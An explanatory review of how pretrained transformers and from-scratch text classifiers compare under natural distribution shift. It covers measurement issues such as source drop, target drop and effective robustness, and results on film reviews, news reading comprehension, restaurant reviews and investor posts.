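# Pretrained versus from-scratch text models under natural distribution shift

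## Which models are compared, and what makes a distribution shift natural?

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for instance marking a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not spam. Some classifiers take two texts and label the relation between them, such as whether one sentence follows from the other (natural language inference) or whether the two mean the same thing (paraphrase). Developers usually build a classifier by collecting correctly labelled examples, fitting a model to most of them and scoring it on the rest. Because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, the result is an in-distribution score. In use, the texts often come from a different source. For example, a classifier fitted to film reviews may be used on restaurant reviews, and its accuracy on this out-of-distribution (OOD) text may be much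 lower.

Around 2018, researchers began to replace models that learn a task mainly from labelled examples with pretrained transformers, large networks that first learn to predict words in a huge body of unlabelled text. The newer models score higher in-distribution. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested them broadly and found that they also hold up better when the text changes. The margin is not always large. In *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, a simple word-counting model trails a BERT-type transformer by about 4 points on familiar data and about 3 on unfamiliar data.

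### From a review to a label

Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, uses the film review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" as an example. The review is short enough to trace through each kind of model.

A bag-of-words model counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text and throws away the order. Here five words get a count of 1 and the many thousands of others get 0. A common way to turn the counts into a label is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of the textbook. Training gives every word a weight, positive if the word is evidence for a good review and negative if it is evidence for a bad one. The model multiplies counts by weights, adds them up with a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a probability:

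z = w · x + b, and P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are −0.2 for "entirely", −1.4 for "predictable", 0 for "and", −1.3 for "lacks" and +0.7 for "energy", and that b is 0.1. Then z is −2.1 and the probability of a positive review is about 0.11. The model correctly labels the review negative, but "energy" raised that probability because the counts don't connect it to "lacks". For the same reason, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are identical inputs. A word that never occurred in the labelled training reviews has no useful weight, which is a concern when the topic changes. Bag-of-words models are still used because they take little compute and, as *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) points out, need no pretrained model.

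Static word vectors address the problem of unseen words. Word2vec and GloVe use a large corpus to give each word one fixed list of numbers, often a few hundred long, so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. The simplest classifier built on them averages the vectors of the five words and passes the average to a small neural network. If "predictable" never appeared in training but "formulaic" did, their vectors may be close enough for what the classifier learned about "formulaic" to apply to "predictable". However, averaging still discards word order, and similar surroundings do not guarantee similar sentiment. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" among the word2vec vectors was "good".

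Two other models keep some of the word order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the word vectors one at a time, updating a summary vector as it goes. At each word, learned filters called gates control how much of the old summary to drop and how much new information to add. Smith (2026) describes these operations in *Natural Language Processing*. When the network reaches "energy", its summary can still contain some information about "lacks". The summary after the last word goes to the classifier.

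A ConvNet (convolutional network) looks for short patterns instead. In Kim's version a filter with weights w slides along the text and computes, for each window of h words,

c_i = f(w · x_(i:i+h−1) + b),

where x_(i:i+h−1) is the word vectors of the window laid end to end and f is a simple nonlinear function. With h = 3 the review has three windows, the last being "and lacks energy". The model keeps only the highest value that the filter produces anywhere in the text. Kim used 100 filters for each of three window sizes, so every review, long or short, comes down to 300 numbers, and a final layer turns those into label probabilities.

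BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) handles the review differently from the start. It cuts the text into pieces from a list of 30,000 words and word fragments, so even a rare word has some representation. It then puts a special marker in front. In BERT Base, the smaller version, each piece becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through twelve layers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention recomputes each vector from all the others, to its left and to its right. The vector for "energy" is therefore different after "lacks" than after "full of". The model then multiplies the marker's final vector by a small table of weights to get a score for each label.

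For a two-way sentiment task, that table holds 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights and is the only new part of the model. The other 110 million or so weights (340 million in BERT Large) come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues pretrained the network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. The model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on the labelled reviews, adjusting all the weights, old and new. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour per task on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor.

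### How much outside text the older models use

The older models are usually described as "trained from scratch" or "without pretraining". In these models, the encoder, the part that combines the words into a summary, learns only from the labelled task data. The labels can mislead, because most from-scratch models in this literature start from word2vec or GloVe vectors, which were trained on enormous corpora. Kim used vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on roughly 3 billion. Of the models described so far, only the bag of words uses no outside text.

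This outside text affects the scores. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, Kim's ConvNet reached 82.7% with randomly initialised vectors and 86.8% with fixed word2vec vectors. An LSTM on GloVe vectors and a fine-tuned BERT both use outside text, but it shapes only the word vectors in the LSTM and the whole network in BERT. The two models also differ in architecture and greatly in size, so we cannot tell from a higher BERT score alone which of these differences caused it.

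Transformers don't have to be pretrained either. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of classifiers for maintenance and safety reports, includes a transformer trained from scratch because pretrained models could not be brought into one company's computing environment. Such models are rare in the comparisons, but they are needed to separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining.

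### What counts as natural

In the broadest sense, distribution shift means only that the test data and the training data follow different distributions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this definition too broad to be useful in practice. That seems right, since test data made of random gibberish would qualify. The formal definition in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) is equally broad. It describes a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over texts and labels, so a shift from source S to target T is any case where P_S(X, Y) ≠ P_T(X, Y). A shift is natural when the training and test data are both real bodies of text that differ in source, genre, topic or date, and nobody has edited or selected the test texts to make a model fail.

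That excludes three kinds of test, all of which Calderon and colleagues class as synthetic. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, say by swapping in synonyms, until a model gets them wrong. Synthetic edits change text by rule, such as by adding typing errors. Challenge sets test whether a model relies on one suspected shortcut. HANS, for example, consists of inference problems that a model will get wrong if it takes shared words as a sign of entailment.

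Such tests are useful for diagnosis. For example, a model that fails HANS probably relies on word overlap. But because the builders of a challenge set choose a failure and then collect cases of it, the score doesn't measure how often the same shortcut will cause errors in, say, next month's customer emails. After running more than 14,000 natural domain shifts, Calderon and colleagues concluded that challenge sets tend to overstate the problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that techniques effective against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on real data. This result may not apply to text, and *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, calls for more systematic work on how robustness to synthetic and natural shifts is related in language models. Still, success on one kind of test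 may not carry over to the other.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 400 papers, puts an intermediate category between natural and generated shifts. It covers real text that an experimenter splits in an unnatural way, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set. "Natural" describes the difference between two collections, so the collections themselves can include text written or generated for a dataset. For example, crowd workers wrote half of each sentence pair in MNLI, a standard inference dataset, and software generated the questions in the reading-comprehension set ReCoRD.

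A natural shift can also change the right label for a text, as well as the wording. In the simplest case, covariate shift, the texts change while the right label for any given text stays the same. But Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. A model that gets the mascara review wrong is applying what it correctly learned from software reviews, not failing to understand an unfamiliar phrase. General competence in English won't help unless the model also identifies the kind of product being reviewed.

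For pretrained models, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) refers to the labelled training data. A restaurant review is OOD for a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, even though similar text may have been in the pretraining corpus. Hupkes and colleagues therefore treat the shift between pretraining and later data as separate from the shift between fine-tuning and test data, but few comparisons control both.

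### Building a shifted test

Researchers get a natural shift from existing data in one of two ways. They can split one dataset by its metadata, such as restaurant type or text genre, then train on one part and test on another. Or they can pair two datasets that others collected for the same task.

Splitting a dataset keeps the collection and labelling procedure largely constant, so a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to the change of topic or genre. However, the shift may be slight. For example, reviewers complain about Italian and Chinese restaurants in much the same words. Pairing two datasets produces bigger shifts but changes several things at once. SST-2 contains terse remarks by professional critics, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. If a model trained on one does badly on the other, the cause could be the difference in length, vocabulary, writers or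 labelling.

Hendrycks and colleagues used both methods, pairing SST-2 with IMDb and splitting five other datasets. They tested thirteen models: a bag of words; six that combine word2vec or GloVe with averaging, an LSTM or a ConvNet; DocQA, an older reading-comprehension system that uses GloVe; and five pretrained transformers. The transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa Large (similar to BERT but pretrained on more data), ALBERT (a variant of BERT) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT's outputs).

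The team tuned every model's settings on in-distribution data only and adapted no model to the target, so the test imitates an unforeseen shift. This setup is stricter than domain adaptation, a separate line of research in which a model may learn from target text before the test.

By no means every model ran on every dataset, however. The full results cover the following.

| Dataset and task | Shift | From-scratch models | Pretrained transformers |
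|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb, sentiment | Critics' short reviews and viewers' long ones, in both directions | Bag of words, all six word-vector models | BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa |
| Yelp, sentiment | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Bag of words, all six word-vector models | DistilBERT, BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa |
| Amazon, star rating | Five clothing and two entertainment categories | None | BERT Base |
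| STS-B, sentence similarity | Between two news sources, and between two caption sources | Bag of words, all six word-vector models | BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa |
| ReCoRD, reading comprehension | CNN and Daily Mail articles, in both directions | DocQA | DistilBERT, BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa |
| MNLI, inference | From telephone conversations to letters and face-to-face conversations | None | DistilBERT, BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa |

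Amazon and MNLI thus have no from-scratch scores. Results on them can show that a pretrained model performs consistently under a shift, but not that it does so better than an LSTM would have. The comparison in the paper's title uses the other five datasets, and for reading comprehension it includes only one older system. ALBERT appears in a comparison of model sizes but not in the full results.

The models also differ in how they process pairs of sentences. The word-vector models encoded each sentence separately and then measured the similarity of the two vectors. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the standard BERT procedure, which encodes both sentences together, so each word's representation can depend on every word in the other sentence. Part of any advantage the pretrained models have on STS-B could come from this joint encoding rather than from pretraining.

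### The claims to be tested

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly claim that pretrained transformers lose substantially less performance under natural shift than bag-of-words models, LSTMs and ConvNets. In the most striking example, an LSTM lost over 35 points on sentence similarity while RoBERTa's score rose slightly, but that result comes from one pair of caption sources.

They also claim that pretrained transformers are better at OOD detection, which means recognising an input unlike the training data so that the system can decline to answer. They say many older models are often worse than chance at this. Their evidence comes from classifiers trained on SST-2 and then given texts from five other datasets.

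They have less evidence for their other claims, which concern what makes one pretrained model more robust than another. They report that larger models are not reliably more robust, and that distillation, the imitation training that produced DistilBERT, can harm robustness. They also report that larger and more varied pretraining data can improve it, citing RoBERTa's lead over BERT Large. But those two models differ in more than their data, since RoBERTa also drops the task of judging whether one passage follows another.

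Hendrycks and colleagues leave open why pretraining helps, but they reject the explanation that pretrained models are simply more accurate across the board, because higher accuracy has not reliably meant a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD scores. This argument depends on how well the gap measures robustness.

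## How is the loss under shift measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Hendrycks and colleagues judge robustness by the gap between a model's accuracy on text from its training source and its accuracy on text from another source. This gap can be large because the model handles unfamiliar text badly or because the second test is harder. Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews scores 90% on book reviews and 75% on airline reviews. If a classifier trained on airline reviews also scores only 75% on airline reviews, the change of source explains none of the 15-point gap.

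### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate the two possibilities. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source data, ST the score of that same model on the target data, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target data. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

and so

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The last term, called the in-domain difference, compares two models that are each tested on the domain they were trained on, so it involves no shift. It is positive when the target is the harder domain.

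In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, so its source drop is 15 both times. A model trained on the first of those domains would score 80 there, and a model trained on the second would score 70 there, so the target drops are 5 and −5. A negative target drop means that a model trained on another domain beats one trained on the target domain. Calderon and colleagues suggest this could happen if a model trained on elementary maths solves the warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate set learns very little because most of it is too hard.

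When a model moves from a hard domain to an easy one, its score can rise and still be well below what a model trained on the easy domain would get. A developer who only compares the model's scores on the two domains will see an improvement and could miss this gap.

The source drop measures how far the in-distribution test overstated accuracy in use, which matters to anyone deploying the model. The target drop measures how much accuracy the developer could gain by labelling target data instead, and it's the better guide to whether a model generalises. However, it requires enough labelled target data to train a second model, and the two training sets should be of similar size. With few target examples, the second model's target accuracy (TT) will be low, and the target drop will look small even if the first model generalises poorly.

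*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, uses a less demanding substitute where it can. It trains one model on a mixture of source and target data and tests it on the target. This may understate the attainable score because the model has to fit both distributions, but it shows whether a single model can handle both.

Some published gaps are neither kind of drop. For its Amazon reviews, *WILDS* compares average accuracy (71.9%) with accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile (53.8%). The test reviewers are new to the model, but its performance at the low end was similar for reviewers it had trained on. Most of the 18-point gap therefore seems to come from differences between reviewers rather than from the shift to new reviewers.

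### The ReCoRD results, measured both ways

Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on ReCoRD in both directions, so both drops can be calculated from their scores, which are percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer. They report only the source drops, and the target drops below are new calculations. Each drop column gives the shift from CNN to Daily Mail first, then the reverse.

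| Model | CNN → CNN | CNN → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → CNN | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 9.3, −6.1 | 1.1, 2.1 |
| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 10.2, −7.2 | 1.9, 1.1 |
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 6.5, −3.6 | 1.5, 1.4 |
| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 7.4, −4.3 | 1.4, 1.7 |
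| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 | −0.7, 0.0 | 0.8, −1.5 |

Measured by target drop, BERT has almost no robustness advantage over DocQA, the older system without pretraining. On the move to Daily Mail, the source drop is 6.5 points for BERT Base and 9.3 for DocQA, which makes BERT Base look more robust. But a DocQA model trained on the Daily Mail scores only 30.8 there, so the shift itself accounts for just 1.1 points of DocQA's loss, compared with 1.5 for BERT Base. In the other direction, the target drop is 2.1 for DocQA and 1.4 for BERT Base. Averaged over both directions, DocQA loses 1.6 points and the three BERT models about 1.5. BERT Base is still 14 to 17 points more accurate than DocQA in every column.

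RoBERTa is the exception, with an average drop slightly below zero. Even so, its lead over DocQA on the move from CNN to Daily Mail mostly reflects how the two models perform on each dataset without a shift. Their source drops differ by 10.0 points, of which 9.7 come from the in-domain difference and only 0.3 from the target drop. When trained on the same dataset it is tested on, DocQA does 8.2 points worse on Daily Mail than on CNN, whereas RoBERTa does 1.5 points better. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference in difficulty between the two test sets, which they say larger transformers pretrained on more data can bridge. The difference in difficulty therefore depends partly on the model, and RoBERTa has largely overcome it with or without a shift.

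This comparison covers one pair of news sources and one older system, and differences of half a point could easily be chance. The number of points lost also depends on how well the model scored to begin with. A model that gets few answers right can lose only a few, and one that gives the same answer to everything loses nothing on a test with balanced labels. As a share of the attainable score, BERT Base loses about 3% in each direction and DocQA 4% and 5%, so the pretrained model has a small advantage.

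### How often the two drops disagree

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark in which every domain can be source or target, with equal amounts of training data within each task. It has seven tasks with five or six domains each, including sentiment (five kinds of Amazon product, plus airlines), inference (five MNLI genres) and question answering (six subject areas of Wikipedia). The average source drop must equal the average target drop in such a design, because SS and TT are averaged over the same set of scores. The ReCoRD averages above agree for the same reason. The two measures can differ on single shifts and on any selection of shifts that favours hard targets.

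On single shifts, the source drop and target drop differ a lot. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference explained 83% of the variation in source drops on inference but only 6% of the variation in target drops. The figures were 75% and 14% for question answering, and 34% and 8% for sentiment. A large source drop on inference therefore mostly indicates that the target domain is hard.

A short derivation explains why. Across all pairs of domains SS and TT have the same variance, so

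Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)].

If the OOD score correlates more strongly with the difficulty of the target than with the model's score on its source domain, source drops vary more widely around the common average, so any single source drop is a worse estimate of that average. This was clearly the case for inference, where the OOD score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. For sentiment, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.42 and 0.28.

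The target drop can be larger than the source drop. On sentiment, RoBERTa Large had a worst source drop of 13.9 points and a worst target drop of 19.8. The target drop on sentiment also tracked the difference between domains more closely than the source drop did. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between the word frequencies of each pair of domains. On sentiment, this distance had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop, but on inference it predicted neither drop.

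The results show a real loss under shift. If shifts had no effect, SS, TT and ST would fall in random order, and ST would be the lowest a third of the time. In most tasks, ST was the lowest for fine-tuned models in more than half of the shifts. However, the average loss was usually small. For the two largest classifiers, RoBERTa Large and DeBERTa Large (a later model of the same type), it was 2 to 3 points on sentiment, about 1.5 on inference and under half a point on question answering. The exception was aspect-based sentiment, where the model has to judge the opinion about each feature of a product separately, and the average loss was 22 to 24 points.

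These averages come from domains with matched label proportions, which real sources rarely have. When Calderon and colleagues let the share of unanswerable questions vary between subject areas, RoBERTa Large's average drop on question answering rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6. More importantly, all 21 models in the study were pretrained, so its strong evidence about how to measure loss under shift doesn't show whether an LSTM would lose more.

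A human baseline is another check on difficulty, and it needs no target training data. If careful people also do worse on the new test, its questions may be ambiguous or its labels wrong. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) included a human baseline for new versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set built on Wikipedia. People lost at most 3 points, while models lost far more. A human baseline cannot replace TT, because it shows what is possible in principle, not what a given kind of model can learn from target data.

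### When a more accurate model has less to lose

Even with equally hard tests, a strong model and a weak one start from different in-distribution accuracies, which makes their losses hard to compare. In an invented example, one model falls from 80% to 70% and another from 95% to 92%. The first loses 10 points and the second only 3, but the odds of a correct answer fall by about 40% for both, from 4 to 2.3 and from 19 to 11.5. Whether the second model is more robust, or only more accurate, depends on what accuracy under shift we would expect of any model that scores 95% in-distribution.

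Effective robustness makes that expectation explicit. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced it by plotting each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy and fitting a trend, β, to a set of standard models. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the trend:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

The fit uses log-odds rather than raw percentages because the points then lie closer to a straight line. If the standard models all lost the same proportion of their odds as the weaker invented model, the trend would predict 91.7% accuracy under shift for the stronger one. The stronger model actually scores 92%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, although its accuracy fell 7 points less than the weaker model's.

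This weakens Hendrycks and colleagues' case against accuracy as the explanation, because higher accuracy does shrink the gap on some shifts. When Miller and colleagues plotted models' scores on questions about Amazon reviews against their scores on similar questions in SQuAD, the trend line had a slope of 1.36. Two models on that line that were 10 points apart on SQuAD would be 13.6 points apart on Amazon. The better model's score would therefore drop 3.6 points less from SQuAD to Amazon, even though neither model has any effective robustness. The slope was 1.19 for Reddit posts and 1.02 for New York Times articles, where accuracy made almost no difference to the gap.

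The result also depends on which models are used to fit the trend. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned transformers, so that group's average deviation from it is about zero by construction. This trend is useful for comparing fine-tuning with other ways of using a pretrained model, but a test of whether pretraining itself helps should use a trend fitted to from-scratch models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only seven from-scratch models on sentiment. These score 80 to 88% on SST-2, while the BERT and RoBERTa models score 92 to 96%, so a line fitted to the seven would have to be extended well beyond the data to reach the pretrained models.

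*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual calculation relies on a single in-distribution test set, and it isn't obvious which set to use when the models have learned from different data. A pretrained model may lie above the line because its pretraining corpus contained text like the target. The trend also doesn't always slope upwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), among image classifiers that had fitted very noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although stopping training early restored the normal pattern.

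A model can also have high effective robustness (ρ) and still perform badly under shift, so readers need the OOD score as well to judge it. On one test of video frames, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy under shift was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the ordinary models they were derived from.

### Small test sets

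None of these measures helps if the scores are too noisy. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the size of their Yelp test sets, but 175 of the 176 scores they report are multiples of 0.2, the step size for 500 reviews. (The exception, 75.1, may be a misprint.) For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 500 reviews is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 points.

A source drop is the difference between scores on two separate test sets, so its 95% margin is about ±3.7 points. The largest of the 48 changes on Yelp for pretrained transformers is 2.8 points. A one-point gain or loss on a single pair of cuisines therefore can't be distinguished from noise, though the results as a whole rule out a large drop. The new SQuAD test sets are much more precise, with about 8,000 questions and an average margin of ±0.6 points in Miller and colleagues' results.

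The target drop has an advantage here because both models answer the same test questions, so some of the random variation from sampling those questions cancels out.

Randomness in training also makes results vary between runs, and a larger test set does not remove this variation. *WILDS* trained each of its models at least three times. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on the group of comments the model classified least accurately. A comparison based on one run per model could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

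### Does success on one shifted test predict success on another?

Most claims about robustness are based on a few OOD test sets, on the assumption that a model that does well on those will do well elsewhere. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for natural language inference. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, MNLI or SNLI. At intervals during training, they scored each model on the test set that matched its training data and on seven others.

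Two OOD scores tend to rise together as a model gets better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each OOD score from the in-distribution score and kept only the residual, the amount by which the model did better or worse than predicted. This is effective robustness applied to successive stages of one model. They then correlated the residuals for every pair of test sets.

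Correlations between test sets showed no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The ranking of models by plain score can also reverse from test to test. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models had similar in-distribution accuracy, 89.0% and 87.4%. OPT led by 21 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it trailed by 18 points and scored slightly below chance. Testing on only one of these sets would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model did better on the other.

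*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found more regularity in image models. In-distribution error predicted OOD error well, and error on other OOD datasets predicted it better. The two findings are compatible, since the image study compared many different models and most of the evidence from Boglioni and colleagues concerns stages of a single training run. Several of their test sets, including HANS and PAWS, are also challenge sets rather than natural shifts. An LSTM and RoBERTa differ much more than two stages of fine-tuning do, and that difference may well carry over from one natural shift to another. But Boglioni and colleagues tested no from-scratch models, so a lead on film reviews still has to be checked separately on inference and reading comprehension.

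## How do the models compare on sentiment?

The pretrained transformers clearly outperform the from-scratch models on film reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ten models on the short critics' reviews in SST-2 and tested them on the long viewers' reviews in IMDb, then did the reverse. In both directions, the weakest pretrained transformer scored about 5 points higher on the unfamiliar reviews than the best from-scratch model. On other sentiment data the gap is often smaller, and some of it reflects higher accuracy on familiar data rather than robustness.

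### Short and long film reviews

The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the ten models. Each drop column lists the shift from SST-2 to IMDb first, then the reverse. The target drops are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 6.7, 7.6 | 12.0, 2.3 |
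| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 9.5, 26.2 | 11.9, 23.8 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 5.3, 11.4 | 9.2, 7.5 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 4.3, 8.0 | 10.0, 2.3 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 3.8, 11.0 | 10.0, 4.8 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.4, 4.2 | 4.3, 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 5.3, 4.3 | 4.6, 5.0 |
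| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 2.8, 3.3 | 1.5, 4.6 |

Source drop and target drop are necessarily equal when averaged over the two directions. On this average, RoBERTa loses about 3 points, BERT Base 4 and BERT Large 5. Five of the seven from-scratch models lose 6 to 8 points. The other two are both built on word2vec. The one that averages word vectors loses 11 points, and the LSTM loses 18.

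For a shift in one direction, the models' ranking depends on whether it is based on source drop or target drop. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the word2vec ConvNet has a larger source drop than RoBERTa (8.0 against 3.3) but a smaller target drop (2.3 against 4.6). In the other direction, the ConvNet's target drop is 10.0 and RoBERTa's is 1.5. The ranking changes because IMDb is easier than SST-2 for from-scratch models but not for pretrained ones. Without a shift, the ConvNet scores 5.7 points higher on IMDb than on SST-2, while RoBERTa scores 1.3 points lower.

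Length is a likely reason, although the experiment did not isolate it. A full-length review usually expresses its verdict several times in different words, so a model can miss some of the clues and still get the label right. Each labelled review also contains more vocabulary to learn from. A pretrained model has already learned most of that vocabulary, so it benefits less from the extra text.

The ConvNet's small target drop on SST-2 is measured against a low baseline, since even a ConvNet trained on SST-2 reaches only 85.3% there. A developer who had trained a ConvNet on long reviews would therefore gain little by labelling short ones. RoBERTa has a larger target drop but is still 8 points more accurate than the ConvNet.

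The IMDb-trained models also allow a fairer test of whether pretrained models are only more accurate on every dataset. BERT Base (91.8%), the GloVe LSTM (91.3%) and the two ConvNets (91.0%) score almost the same on IMDb, so they can be compared without extending a trend line beyond the data. On SST-2, BERT Base scores 87.6% and the other three score 80 to 83%, an effective robustness advantage of 5 to 8 points. However, BERT Base also beats the same three models by 4 to 7 points when all of them train on SST-2. Much of its apparent robustness may be a general advantage on short reviews, which accuracy on long reviews doesn't reveal.

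The word2vec LSTM had the most dramatic drop, from 89.9% to 63.7%, but this result is probably the least representative. The ConvNet with the same vectors fell only to 83.0%, perhaps because its design is less sensitive to review length. A ConvNet keeps each filter's strongest response, so "lacks energy" can produce much the same signal in a ten-word review as in a 300-word one. An LSTM trained on long reviews gives its classifier a summary built up over hundreds of words. After only ten words, that summary may be unlike any the classifier received in training.

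But the design can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 79.9%, level with the GloVe ConvNet. The vectors can't be the whole explanation either, because the ConvNet did better with word2vec than with GloVe, even though averaged word2vec vectors did worse than averaged GloVe vectors (68.5% against 77.5%). Hendrycks and colleagues report one score per model and no spread between training runs, so part of the 16-point difference between the two LSTMs could come from one bad run.

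### Cuisines and product categories

In Hendrycks and colleagues' Yelp results, a change of cuisine hardly affects performance. On average across the twelve shifts between the four restaurant types, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa lose 0.8 to 0.9 points, the LSTMs and ConvNets lose 0.7 to 1.3, and DistilBERT gains about half a point. These differences are within the noise of the Yelp test sets.

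The models that ignore word order do somewhat worse. Bag of words and averaged word2vec lose about 2.5 points, and averaged GloVe loses 3.9, including a fall of 9.9 from American to Chinese restaurants. A ConvNet whose encoder was not pretrained is as robust as RoBERTa on this shift. It is less accurate on unfamiliar cuisines, averaging 89% against RoBERTa's 92%, but BERT Base averages only 90%.

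Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, with 50,000 reviews in each of seven product categories. The model did well when moved between men's, women's and baby clothing but struggled when moved from baby clothing to music. They consider a shift that large closer to a domain adaptation problem, and they didn't test a from-scratch model on it.

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports BERT's F1 scores on IMDb film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets, averaged over eight training runs. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are correct. BERT trained on IMDb scored 91.3 on Amazon reviews, 2.5 points below BERT trained on Amazon. On tweets it scored 69.0, which is 13.6 points below BERT trained on tweets.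 The largest such gap was 18 points, for BERT trained on hotel reviews and tested on film reviews.

The target drop averages about 10 points across all twelve shifts, more than twice BERT Base's loss between SST-2 and IMDb, though F1 and accuracy are not strictly comparable. These results show that a fine-tuned transformer can lose a lot on sentiment, but they include no simple baseline, so they don't show whether an LSTM would lose more.

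### From one investor community to another

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) does include a simple baseline, logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted to give rarer words more influence. It compares this baseline with three pretrained transformers: XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa; ByT5, which reads text byte by byte; and a version of DeBERTa already fine-tuned for aspect-based sentiment. The data are posts from StockTwits, a social network where investors can mark their own posts as bullish (expecting prices to rise) or bearish.

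The models were first trained on posts about cryptocurrencies and tested on posts about stocks. With emojis removed, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.9% for the word-count model, from 81.2% to 75.7% for DeBERTa, from 78.3% to 69.1% for ByT5 and from 73.9% to 70.4% for XLM-R. The word-count model had the largest drop of the four but was still the second most accurate on stock posts. Choosing a model by the size of its drop alone would favor XLM-R over the word-count model, even though XLM-R was less accurate on those posts.

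Performance fell more when the platform changed. When the Bitcoin posts came from Twitter instead of StockTwits, the word-count model's score fell from 83.1% to 64.0%, well below DeBERTa (75.7%) and XLM-R (70.4%). But ByT5, which is also pretrained, fell further, from 78.3% to 57.4%, so pretraining alone didn't prevent a large drop.

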